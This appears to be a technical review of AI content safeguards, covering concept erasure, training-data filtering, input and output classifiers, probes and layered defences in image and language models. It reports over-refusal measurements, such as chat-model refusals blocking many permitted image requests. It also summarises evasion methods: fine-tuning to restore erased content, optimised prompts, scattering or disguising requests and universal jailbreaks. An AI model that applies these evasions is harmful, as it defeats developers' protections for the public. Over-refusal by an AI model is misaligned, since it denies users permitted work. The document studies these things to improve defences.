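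Erasing one artist's style from a model can also change the pictures it makes in other artists' styles. Farashah and colleagues used their method to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 3.5, then compared pictures from before and after on a measure of visible difference that is 0 for identical images. Pictures changed by 0.46 when the prompt named Van Gogh and by 0.26 when it named another artist. Their method was the most selective of the three they tried on that model.

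Damage can also build up as the list of erased concepts grows. Zheng and colleagues erased ten everyday objects from Z-Image at once. With an ESD-style edit, between 3% and 50% of pictures still showed the erased object, depending on the object, and the model's GenEval score fell to 15.2. Their own method removed all ten objects from the test images and kept the score at 60.1. Erasing the objects one after another worked about as well, which matters to a company whose policy changes over time. But the method needs a replacement for each concept, such as swords for umbrellas, and a poor choice can teach the model an unnatural or biased substitute.

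### Deep Ignorance: filtering knowledge from a language model

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a language model without text about biology relevant to biological weapons keeps it from acquiring that knowledge. As a fairly harmless stand-in, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses).

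To build their filter, they used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Any training document with at least two of those terms went to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. More than 90% of documents never needed the classifier, so filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught. This removed 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. When the classifier also reviewed the smaller set, 4.96% was removed, so the classifier kept nearly half of what the word list alone would have removed.

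The team then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. Filtering caused no visible loss on tests of other knowledge. Measuring the missing knowledge was harder, because always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without comparing them. On that version, the filtered models scored no better than chance. On ordinary multiple choice, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, though circuit breaking lowered scores slightly more.

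The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology through fine-tuning. The models still resisted substantially after 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what safeguards added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking in a model that had learned the biology. Circuit breaking seems to have hidden knowledge that filtering had mostly kept from forming.

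**Information in the prompt.** Filtering did much less when the prompt contained the facts. The team wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and supplied the relevant abstract with each one. The filtered models answered well because they could still use facts they lacked when given them, as they could if connected to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search engine could also look up the answer without the model, which limits the extra harm. A company hosting a model could even use this to its advantage by connecting the model to a biology database for trusted users only.

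Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when given the abstract. The combination also held up better than filtering alone against prompts containing worked examples and against direct interference with the activations. The two safeguards therefore tended to fail on different attacks, which is what a company wants from a second layer. But no version withstood fine-tuning and supplied text used together, so an adaptive attacker who can do both can get past both layers.

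The team also trained models on false biology, expecting this to strengthen the effect. The training did not convincingly improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the real questions. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

These models were small, text-only and not trained as chatbots, and they answered questions about a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The comparison between methods is still unusually clean because the models shared an architecture and were trained on the same amount of data. The tests don't show whether a filtered image model would resist fine-tuning equally well, and the evidence on edited image models is less encouraging.

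### Does erasure survive the release of the weights?

The main argument for erasure is that it is built into the weights a developer releases, unlike filters and account monitoring, and that it aims to remove an ability that refusal training leaves in place. One sign of the need is an analysis, cited by Zheng and colleagues, of 40.6 million images posted to Civitai, a site for sharing open image models and their output. The share flagged as not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. Much of that material is probably legal and allowed on the site, so the figures are better evidence of demand for such images than of misuse.

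People who download open image models often fine-tune them, usually for innocent reasons. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, tested how fine-tuning affects the removal of content. They removed guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5 with seven methods, then taught each edited model to draw a particular dog from four photographs. This training involved no pictures of guns. The table shows how often guns appeared before and after the training, with ranges covering three common fine-tuning techniques.

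| Erasure method | Plain prompts, before | Plain prompts, after | Optimised prompts, before | Optimised prompts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2% | 6–24% | 20% | 46–60% |
| UCE | 8% | 10–14% | 36% | 42–56% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 26% | 28–32% | 64% | 56–70% |
| SPM | 22% | 24–30% | 60% | 60–68% |
| Co-Erasing | 0% | 10–14% | 10% | 38–48% |
| ResAlign | 4% | 4–8% | 36% | 34–56% |
| SHACE | 0% | 2–6% | 10% | 16–22% |

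With Co-Erasing, the model produced no guns on plain prompts at release, but after it was fine-tuned to depict a dog, up to one prompt in seven produced one. Tests at release are therefore a poor guide to how well an edit will hold up afterwards. Violations did not always increase after fine-tuning, however. On a second set of adversarial prompts, ESD's violation rate fell from 47% to between 24% and 32%.

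SHACE, the method Li and colleagues propose, held up best. It makes the edit without changing 30 attention heads, small units within the attention layers, that fine-tuning tends not to alter. After one kind of fine-tuning, guns returned in 6% of cases with SHACE, compared with 34% when no heads were protected. Li and colleagues attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning tending to pull these stable heads back towards their original behaviour, which undoes any edit made there. Yet protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, gave a rate of 4% on plain prompts. The choice of heads did matter for optimised prompts, but much of that difference existed before the fine-tuning on dogs. Limiting where the edit is made clearly helps, but the case for protecting these particular heads is weaker.

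None of this covers attempts to restore the content. Li and colleagues say that weight edits, including their own, come with no general guarantee against deliberate relearning. Zheng and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their tests because retraining can in principle bring erased concepts back, and Farashah and colleagues leave it to future work. Two of the most effective recent edits are therefore untested against fine-tuning, which is a large gap because anyone can fine-tune a model with open weights.

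Removed content is harder to restore when good training data is hard to get. Computing power isn't much of an obstacle, since the Deep Ignorance attack took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, but finding good training text may be. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and O'Brien and colleagues expect dangerous material to be harder to assemble. Pictures of guns or of Van Gogh's paintings are free online. Erasing common visual content therefore probably gives less protection against a determined person than filtering out rare technical knowledge does.

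Indirect prompts can also recover removed content, and they require no retraining. Having the weights helps, because an attacker can optimise prompts against the exact model. In Nguyen and Patel's tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, optimised prompts recovered Van Gogh's style in every case after UCE, in 80% of cases after ESD and in 26% after STEREO, a 2025 method built to resist such prompts. For pictures of churches, the rates were 58% after ESD and 20% after STEREO. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities from the same model and found recovery rates of 92% after ESD, 76% after UCE and 4% after their own method. Resistance to indirect prompts has improved a great deal since 2023, more convincingly than resistance to fine-tuning.

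Erasing content from an open-weight model still stops people who use the model unmodified from obtaining that content, and the better edits survive a good deal of ordinary customisation. But a developer who relies on erasure has to get it right before release, because no one can recall downloaded copies.

### Which content can a developer erase?

Erasure works best on content that has a name, such as "gun", "Van Gogh" or "nudity", and that a detector can recognise in a picture. Every test above used content of this kind. Objects are the easiest to erase, since a replacement is usually available and almost any viewer would agree on whether the object is in the picture. Styles are harder because they overlap with one another, and "unsafe" is harder still because it covers unrelated things. On Z-Image, Zheng and colleagues' method left 1.1% of sexual content when that was the only target, and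 4.1% of unsafe content overall when there were seven targets.

Celebrities can be erased from a model much as objects can. Farashah and colleagues removed one, five and ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, and a face-recognition model then identified the erased people in under 1% of images. Recognition of 100 other celebrities fell from 89.8% in the original model to 89.7% after one erasure and 82.6% after ten. If this decline continued, erasing thousands of public figures would be a serious problem, but three data points are too few to extrapolate that far. Some competing methods also scored well because many of their images contained no face to recognise. With ESD, only 66% to 74% of the images of erased celebrities contained a detectable face.

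An image model generally hasn't learned the name or face of a private person, such as the colleague in the earlier ChatGPT example, so there is nothing to erase. The user supplies the likeness by uploading a photograph, much as the abstract supplied the biology in the Deep Ignorance test. Zheng and colleagues tested only text prompts, and say their results don't cover image inputs or editing tools. To prevent this misuse by erasure, a developer would have to remove the ability to edit photographs of people, which is what the product is meant to do.

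Even for famous people, the policy seldom forbids the likeness itself. A convincing fake photograph of a politician under arrest combines a face, police officers and handcuffs, all of which people may legitimately want to draw. Erasing the politician from the model would prevent that picture, but also every permitted portrait and cartoon. Erasing handcuffs would make even less sense. No weight in the model corresponds to the harm, which comes from the combination and from what viewers will believe.

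O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other studies, in which filtering toxic text out of the training data sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on any particular knowledge. This hypothesis rests on a handful of experiments. If it holds, the best candidates for removal are specific facts that few documents contain. A layer with access to the request has to catch content that is harmful only because its subject didn't consent or because of how someone uses it.

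## Laboratory tests of input filters and output classifiers

The layers that check each request or result range from a list of forbidden words to a second AI model that reasons through the company's policy. The designs below are ordered roughly from cheapest to most expensive. Researchers have tested most of them on text, so there is less evidence on image filters.

### Word lists

A word list blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. It takes almost no computation to run, and anyone can see why it blocked a prompt. A slightly more refined filter counts words and learns a weight for each. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, built one from up to 20,000 words and word pairs to detect prompts that try to override a model's instructions. They compared it with transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The transformers did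 best on prompts like those in their training data and on one set of unfamiliar prompts. But the word-counting filter was unexpectedly competitive on a test whose harmless prompts contained suspicious-looking words.

Trained classifiers can raise false alarms over suspicious words, which is the usual complaint about word lists. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that one classifier, ProtectAI-v2, flagged 46% of harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks. Two versions of another, Prompt-Guard, flagged 19% and 13%.

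### Stable Diffusion's image checker

A word list can't check a picture. Stable Diffusion's original checker did so by comparing embeddings. It used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a list of numbers *e*, so that images with similar content get similar numbers. The checker held 17 fixed embeddings *cᵢ* for unwanted concepts, each with its own threshold *τᵢ*, and blocked the image if, for any of them:

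cos(*e*, *cᵢ*) + *a* > *τᵢ*

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. The adjustment *a* was normally 0, but it rose to 0.01 if the image matched any of three more embeddings, which represented concepts that called for special care. Such a match didn't block the image, but it made the other 17 tests slightly stricter. If an image was blocked, the user received a black picture instead.

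A developer can extend a checker like this by adding an embedding and a threshold, without retraining. But the checker represents each concept with a single embedding and doesn't use the prompt, so it can't determine whether a picture is medical, artistic or an edit of a real person's photograph.

### Probes

A language model computes thousands of internal activations for every token it reads or writes. A probe reuses them. It joins the activations at token *t* into one list, *ψₜ*, and computes a weighted sum:

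*zₜ* = *W* · *ψₜ* + *b*

A high *zₜ* indicates harmful content. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

Training a probe to judge text as it appears is awkward, because the labels describe whole exchanges and a harmful answer may begin harmlessly. The Anthropic team therefore averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word wouldn't trigger it, and weighted each position's training error in proportion to exp(*z̄ₜ*/*τ*), where *z̄ₜ* is the averaged score and *τ* sets how sharply the weight rises with it. Positions with low scores then count for little, while a high score in a harmless text counts heavily.

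When the probe's threshold was set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of recorded attacks succeeded. That was almost as few as with a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. The probe also needs access to the model's activations, so a company that rents a model through someone else's interface generally can't add one.

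### Trained classifiers

A separate classifier learns from labelled examples and is not given the written policy, so changing the policy requires new labels and more training. Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026), in *Iris Content Guard*, describe an open-weight classifier that the AI company Reflection built to review logged conversations. They started from a 32-layer language model and kept only the first 18 layers, because layer 18 predicted violations better than the final layer did. They then replaced the part that generates text with one that gives a score for each of 14 kinds of harm.

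The classifier was trained partly on 60,361 conversations labelled by a panel of language models. The panel's labels matched those of the majority of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of responses. Some of the training labels were therefore probably wrong, or at least open to dispute.

### Reasoning models and gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, released in October 2025, apply a written policy and return their reasoning along with a verdict. A company can change the policy by editing the text. OpenAI first developed this approach for an internal tool called Safety Reasoner.

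The table gives results from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the first column of figures, an item counts as correct only if the model gives the right answer under every policy supplied. The other two columns show F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on two public datasets.

| Model | All policies correct | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, F1 | ToxicChat, F1 |
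|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |

The extra training clearly helped, but the larger safeguard model was little or no better than the smaller one. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but gives no figures.

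In Reflection's test, both versions of gpt-oss-safeguard trailed Iris by more than 10 points of F1 and used at least twice as much computing per item. Reflection used its own benchmark and policy, which probably favoured Iris. It also tested the models on public benchmarks, after removing items whose labels conflicted with its policy. Iris still beat the other specialised classifiers there but came slightly behind the best general reasoning model. *AdaGuard* (2026) also suggests that size matters less than training. Its guard model, with 4 billion parameters, came within 0.2 points of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b.

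Reasoning models have a further weakness when a company needs few false alarms. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model, almost tied with Iris on requests, with an F1 of 88.5% against 88.8%. When Ovalle and colleagues let each model flag at most 5% of harmless requests, Iris caught 78.6% of the harmful ones and DeepSeek only 46.6%. A model that reasons before giving a verdict usually assigns it a probability close to 0 or 1. Correct flags and false alarms then have nearly the same score, so raising the threshold removes both.

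A written policy is most useful for harms that a classifier's fixed categories don't cover. *SafePro* (2026) tested whether safeguards could recognise unsafe requests for professional work. Given a policy written for the test, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b detected 50.5% of them, while Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories, detected 10.9%.

The policy also has to be detailed. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) asked general-purpose models to apply the rules of the social network Bluesky to 4,000 posts, which the researchers had also labelled by hand. When the prompt contained only short definitions, the models flagged far more than people did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags and raised F1 by up to 25%. The longer prompt slowed one open model only modestly, from about 61 posts a minute to 49.

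Running a reasoning model on every item takes a lot of computing. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took as much as 16% of all computing in some recent launches, even though OpenAI doesn't run its Safety Reasoner on everything. For biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers with high recall first pick out content on the subject, and Safety Reasoner checks only that content. Sometimes it runs in the background, which avoids a delay, but a user may then see part of an answer before the check is finished.

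### What prompts and outputs reveal

With false positives limited to 5%, Iris caught 93.2% of harmful responses, compared with 78.6% of harmful requests. The comparison isn't quite even, because Iris also reads the request when it judges a response. Still, the response shows what the request leaves unclear, such as whether a vaguely worded question will lead to dangerous detail. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), the first of Anthropic's two papers on the subject, reports that rewording a harmful request as a bland technical question was one of the two most successful strategies against Anthropic's system.

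When a chatbot displays its answer word by word, an output classifier that waits for the full answer delays the user, while one that judges a partial answer may act only after the user has read something harmful. Anthropic trains its output classifier to predict, at every token, whether the finished answer will be harmful, and stops the answer when the prediction passes a threshold. When the researchers cut off answers at that point, 117 of 10,000 attacks had already produced harmful information. During testing, an error in the surrounding software also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had raised a flag.

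An input filter saves the cost of answering the requests it blocks, but this saving is usually small. The filter in the earlier example flagged 10,940 of a million requests. If all requests cost the same to answer, blocking those would save about 1.1% of the cost of generation, so the filter would save money overall only if checking a request cost less than about 1.1% as much as answering it. Most of the saving would come from refusing permitted requests.

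Checking text prompts can also take a lot of computing. In a sample of traffic from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot, Sharma and colleagues found an average of about 19,300 tokens of input and 600 of output per exchange. Early blocking makes more sense for pictures and video, where a short prompt can start a large computation. OpenAI runs Safety Reasoner at successive steps during image and video generation, so it can stop a violating result before it is finished. OpenAI hasn't said how much computing this saves.

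### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic designed Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks. A universal jailbreak is a single way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field. The "constitution" is a plain-language list of permitted and prohibited subjects. For chemical weapons, it permits explaining high-school chemistry and prohibits helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

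To turn this list into training data, the researchers used a language model without refusal training to write prompts on each subject, then harmful and harmless answers to them. They had these texts translated and paraphrased, or disguised in ways known from earlier attacks, and added ordinary harmless conversations from contractors. They then trained one model as an input filter and another as an output classifier. Including the permitted subjects improved robustness by more than 40%, because the classifiers could learn the boundary between permitted and prohibited subjects and didn't need such a cautious threshold.

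Anthropic first invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took part actively. It offered up to $15,000 for a method that got the model to answer all ten prohibited questions. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. No submitted method drew out answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a commercial product.

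The researchers then built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons and tested it with automatically generated attacks. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with refusal training alone and 4.4% of the time with the classifiers added. The classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Similar classifiers with broader rules that also covered other weapons of mass destruction refused about 1.74% of traffic.

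The classifiers made more errors on harmless chemistry questions than the average over all traffic suggests. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of fairly easy chemistry questions from one academic test and 26% of questions from a much harder one. They also blocked 3.4% of real users' harmless conversations about chemistry, in addition to those Claude itself refused. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes on the academic tests, so the researchers attribute the mistakes largely to limited understanding of chemistry.

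### Judging the prompt and answer together

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this design. Attackers could get a request past the input filter by scattering it through harmless-looking material, or get the model to word its answer so that it looked harmless without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the prompt as the model writes it. The theoretical work described earlier also supports showing a classifier both the prompt and the answer.

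The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the old pair, so the team put a cheaper classifier in front of it. This arrangement is called a cascade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for detecting objects in pictures, in which a cheap first test discarded most of the candidates. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per item, the second costs *c*₂, and the first passes on a share *s* of the traffic, the average cost is:

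*c*₁ + *s* · *c*₂

In Anthropic's first cascade, the first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second (*c*₁ ≈ *c*₂/3) and passed on about 10% of traffic (*s*). The cascade therefore used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything. The first stage accounted for 77% of that total, so any large further saving had to come from reducing its compute. The final system uses a probe, which needs almost no compute, and passes on 5.5% of traffic. The same formula predicts that this system uses about an eighth of the first cascade's compute, which matches what the team measured. For the exchanges passed on, the final decision combines the probe's score, weighted 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted 0.45.

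The second stage checks only the exchanges that the first stage flags, so it can't catch anything the first stage misses. Developers therefore set a low threshold for flagging in the first stage. In the final system, the probe sends about 100 times as many exchanges to the second stage as the system refuses.

The table compares the four systems. A serious breach is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight prohibited questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

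| System | Serious breaches | Attempts | Breaches per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, relative to the first | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter and output classifier | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-classifier cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

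The reduction in compute is large and convincing, but the improvement in robustness is less certain because there were so few breaches. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about four breaches, so finding only one could be luck. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the team changed the questions and the payments between rounds.

Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the final system needs about 1% more computing and describes its 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original. That comparison uses the 0.38-point figure from 2025. The drop is about a third when measured against the version of the older design in the table, which refused 0.073%. The 0.05% also includes any requests that the system was right to refuse, so the rate of wrongful refusals may be lower.

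### Why a threshold doesn't carry over

To get a false-positive rate of 5%, a developer can score a collection of permitted prompts and choose the threshold that only the top 5% exceed. But if real users' permitted prompts tend to score higher than the collection did, more than 5% of them will exceed the threshold.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this error in *Beyond AUROC*, using several detectors that read a model's internal activity and four small open models. They first set each detector's threshold to give 5% false positives on a tidy collection of written instructions. On real users' prompts to a chatbot, one leading detector's false-positive rate was then between 12% and 27%, depending on the model it was reading. In the earlier example of a service with 999,000 permitted requests, that would mean up to 272,000 over-refusals, where the developer expected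 50,000. Using more prompts of the same kind wouldn't have solved the problem, but setting the threshold on an equally small sample of real users' prompts kept the rate closer to 5%.

Correcting the threshold makes the detector miss more attacks. On Llama 2, it caught an average of 96.5% of attacks with the original threshold and 57% with a threshold set on real users' prompts. At a stricter limit of 1% false positives, no internal detector averaged more than 42% on any model. Anthropic's probe did far better at an even stricter limit, but it had much more training data, covered one narrow field and used the model's answers as well as the prompts.

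Image filters have the same problem. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on one collection of images and found average false positive rates of 16% to 17% on another. Converting the scores into better estimates of probability didn't help. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports that the best threshold for one prompt classifier ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the dataset.

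Precision can hide how often a classifier flags permitted content. In the Bluesky study, the open model gemma4 had a precision of 42% on randomly chosen posts and 87% on posts that Bluesky's own system had already flagged. The second figure is higher largely because 84% of the already flagged posts really did break the rules, compared with about 3% of the random ones. The published rates imply that gemma4 wrongly flagged about 3% of the permitted posts in the random sample and about three-quarters of the permitted posts that Bluesky had flagged. It flagged none of 1,000 posts from news organisations, universities and similar accounts. The same model with the same policy therefore had a false-positive rate of anywhere from zero to about 75%, depending on which permitted posts it was tested on.

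Ovalle and colleagues advise companies to choose thresholds using a labelled sample of their own conversations, but this helps only until the traffic changes. Tehabsim and colleagues found in tests that thresholds set on one service's users transferred imperfectly to another service's users, though better than thresholds set on written instructions did.

### Languages and demographic groups

Most of these tests are in English, and Reflection recommends Iris only for English. Tehabsim and colleagues included harmful requests translated into Zulu, a language few developers are likely to test. With thresholds set on real users' prompts, the same leading detector caught 75% of these requests when reading Llama 3 but 3% when reading Llama 2. Its averages over all attacks were much closer, at 74% on Llama 3 and 57% on Llama 2. A company that serves many languages therefore needs a separate detection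 rate for each.

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages, but it used general-knowledge questions in a chat setting and cautions that the results don't measure how well the models classify content. In its test for social bias, the models scored well at answering questions without relying on stereotypes, but this doesn't show whether they wrongly flag some groups' posts more often than others'. The figures by race for OpenAI's CSAM classifier, described earlier, are much closer to what a company would need.

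### Attackers who adapt

Tehabsim and colleagues tested only published attacks that weren't designed to defeat these detectors, but the results still varied widely. On Llama 2, the detector caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. The attacks had nearly identical scores, just below the threshold, so a small change in either the threshold or the attack could determine whether the detector caught all of the attacks or almost none.

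Fixing one weakness can also create another. This detector compares each prompt with 1,600 stored examples, and the researchers replaced 200 of them with examples resembling an attack it was missing. On Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven kinds of attack fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change slightly reduced detection of the targeted attack and cut the average for the others from 47% to under 10%. After each update, a company has to retest against old attacks as well as new ones.

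Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than ordinary classifiers because an attacker can't easily control a model's internal activity. Tehabsim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which attackers who knew about a probe evaded it. Both may be right, because probes, like erased models, are much easier to evade for an attacker who has the model's weights.

The best evidence on adaptive attackers comes from people paid to break a particular system, and the results depend on who they are and how long they try. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic's later summary mentions one found in a bounty programme. For the two-classifier cascade, no bounty participant found a method that made the system answer every question in nearly full detail. Experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and much effort.

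Disguising a request to get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues took two disguises that had worked and applied them to a set of difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74% correctly without a disguise, 49% with one and 32% with the other. The attacker therefore gets less reliable help, but the difference between the two disguises suggests that a persistent attacker could find one that reduces accuracy less.

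## Developers' tests of complete systems

The laboratory tests above mostly measured one safeguard at a time, and most used text. A developer can test all the safeguards in a picture or video generator together, and can also remove one layer to see what changes. OpenAI has published several such tests in its system cards, some detailed enough to show how much each layer adds to the others.

### What refusals added to 4o image generation

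In March 2025 OpenAI released 4o image generation, a picture generator built into its GPT-4o model. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the chat model can refuse to start the generator. If the model doesn't refuse, classifiers check the prompt and any uploaded image. CSAM classifiers and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policies then check the finished picture.

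OpenAI tested this stack with the input and output filters alone, then with the chat model's refusals added. One set of prompts came from thousands of conversations in which outside testers had attacked the system. On these, the filters alone scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe output and 0.941 for avoiding over-refusal. Adding the model's refusals raised the first score to 0.971 and lowered the second to 0.856.

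The table gives these scores as error rates and adds two other sets of prompts. The last column shows how much of the unsafe output that got past the filters disappeared once the chat model could refuse.

| Source of prompts | Unsafe output | Over-refusal | Remaining unsafe output that refusals removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human attackers | 4.5% → 2.9% | 5.9% → 14.4% | 36% |
| Automated attacks | 3.1% → 2.5% | 10.1% → 17.0% | 19% |
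| Prompts reflecting real use | 7.1% → 6.8% | 0.4% → 0.7% | 4% |

On the human attackers' conversations, refusals removed over a third of the unsafe output that the filters had missed, but more than doubled over-refusal. The permitted requests in this set were probably borderline, since the testers were looking for weak spots. On prompts reflecting real use, refusals blocked very few extra permitted requests but also stopped almost nothing that the filters had missed. These prompts led to more unsafe output than the attacks did, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It drew the prompts from across its safety categories, so they weren't a random sample of traffic.

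When violations are rare, even a 0.3-percentage-point increase in over-refusal can mean blocking many permitted requests for each additional violation stopped. OpenAI doesn't specify the denominators, but if unsafe output is a share of violating requests and over-refusal a share of permitted ones, the effect can be estimated. In the earlier example of a million requests, of which 1,000 violate the policy, adding refusals would stop about three more violations and block about 3,000 more permitted requests. That ratio is roughly the same as for moving from the middle threshold to the low one in the first section's table. The published scores are rounded, so the true ratio could easily be half or twice as large.

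Most of the extra over-refusal came from requests for violent, abusive or hateful imagery. In this category, refusals cut unsafe output from 8.6% to 4.8% on 1,266 human-written examples, while over-refusal rose from 8.3% to 20.5%. For erotic content, unsafe output fell from 2.9% to 2.1% and over-refusal rose from 8.8% to 11.6%. OpenAI's policy generally allows violence in art and fiction, and hateful symbols in educational or critical settings, but forbids some photorealistic gore and praise for extremists. The chat model has to decide before the image exists, which may be why it refused so many permitted requests for violent, abusive or hateful imagery.

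Refusals made no difference to the results for human-written requests for instructions for illegal activities, but there were only 25 of these. A simple proportion of 25 can change only in steps of 4 percentage points, so the published score of 0.999 for avoiding unsafe output must be something else, perhaps an average over repeated runs.

### Joint misses in ChatGPT Images 2.0

Scores with and without a layer show what that layer adds, but not whether two layers miss the same items. OpenAI published the counts needed to work this out for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April 2026. For each violating image, it recorded whether the input filter and the output classifier would have caught it, even if the other layer would have blocked it. In instant mode, the output classifier caught 598 of 685 violating images, the input filter caught 529, and at least one of them caught 658. It follows that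 both caught 469, the output classifier alone caught 129, the input filter alone caught 60, and both missed 27.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Violating images | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught only by the output classifier | 129 | 184 |
| Caught only by the input filter | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both layers | 27 | 58 |
| Joint misses expected if the layers were independent | 20 | 56 |
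| φ | 0.08 | 0.02 |

In instant mode, the output classifier missed 87 images (12.7%) and the input filter missed 156 (22.8%). If their misses were unrelated, they would both have missed 0.127 × 0.228 of the 685 images, or about 20. They actually missed 27, which is 3.94%. Rearranging the earlier formula for joint misses gives the failure correlation:

φ = (0.0394 − 0.1270 × 0.2277) / √(0.1270 × 0.8730 × 0.2277 × 0.7723) ≈ 0.08

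If the layers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in twenty, so the evidence for any correlation in instant mode is weak. In thinking mode, the 58 joint misses are almost exactly the number expected if the layers were independent. The input filter and output classifier were therefore much closer to independent than separately written programs usually are, probably because the filter checks words and the classifier checks a picture.

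Both layers were useful. In instant mode, adding the input filter to the output classifier reduced the number of missed images from 87 to 27. In thinking mode, it reduced the number from 107 to 58, even though the input filter alone caught fewer than half of the violating images.

### When a safer model leaves harder cases

Thinking mode produced violating images less than a third as often as instant mode, but its users would have seen violations almost as often. After both filters, 0.87% of instant mode's images and 0.84% of thinking mode's were uncaught violations.

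The filters caught 96.1% of violating images in instant mode but 87.5% in thinking mode. In thinking mode, 58 violating images got through, compared with about 18 if the filters had matched their instant-mode rate. The largest change was in the input filter, whose recall fell from 77.2% to 47.8%.

Thinking mode's training to turn prohibited requests into safe pictures probably works best on obviously prohibited requests, which are also the easiest for an input filter to catch. The remaining violations come from harder prompts. The two filters can therefore be nearly independent of each other even though both catch some of the same violations that the model's training prevents. Other differences between the modes may also contribute.

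After making a model's training safer, a developer has to measure the filters again on whatever the new model still gets wrong. It can't predict the benefit of the training by multiplying the new violation rate by the filters' old miss rate.

### Violations that the grader misses

All these calculations depend on the automated grader that decided which images violated the policy. Taking the consensus of ten of its judgements reduces random errors, but doesn't help if the grader consistently misses some kind of violation.

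The miss rate excludes any violating image that the grader wrongly passes. This matters most if the grader and the filters miss the same kinds of violation, which is plausible because OpenAI uses reasoning models for both jobs. Suppose that 30 of the 2,427 instant-mode images that the grader passed, just over 1%, were violations that both layers had also missed. The joint miss rate would rise from 3.9% to 8.0%, and φ would rise from 0.08 to about 0.23, making the layers look less independent.

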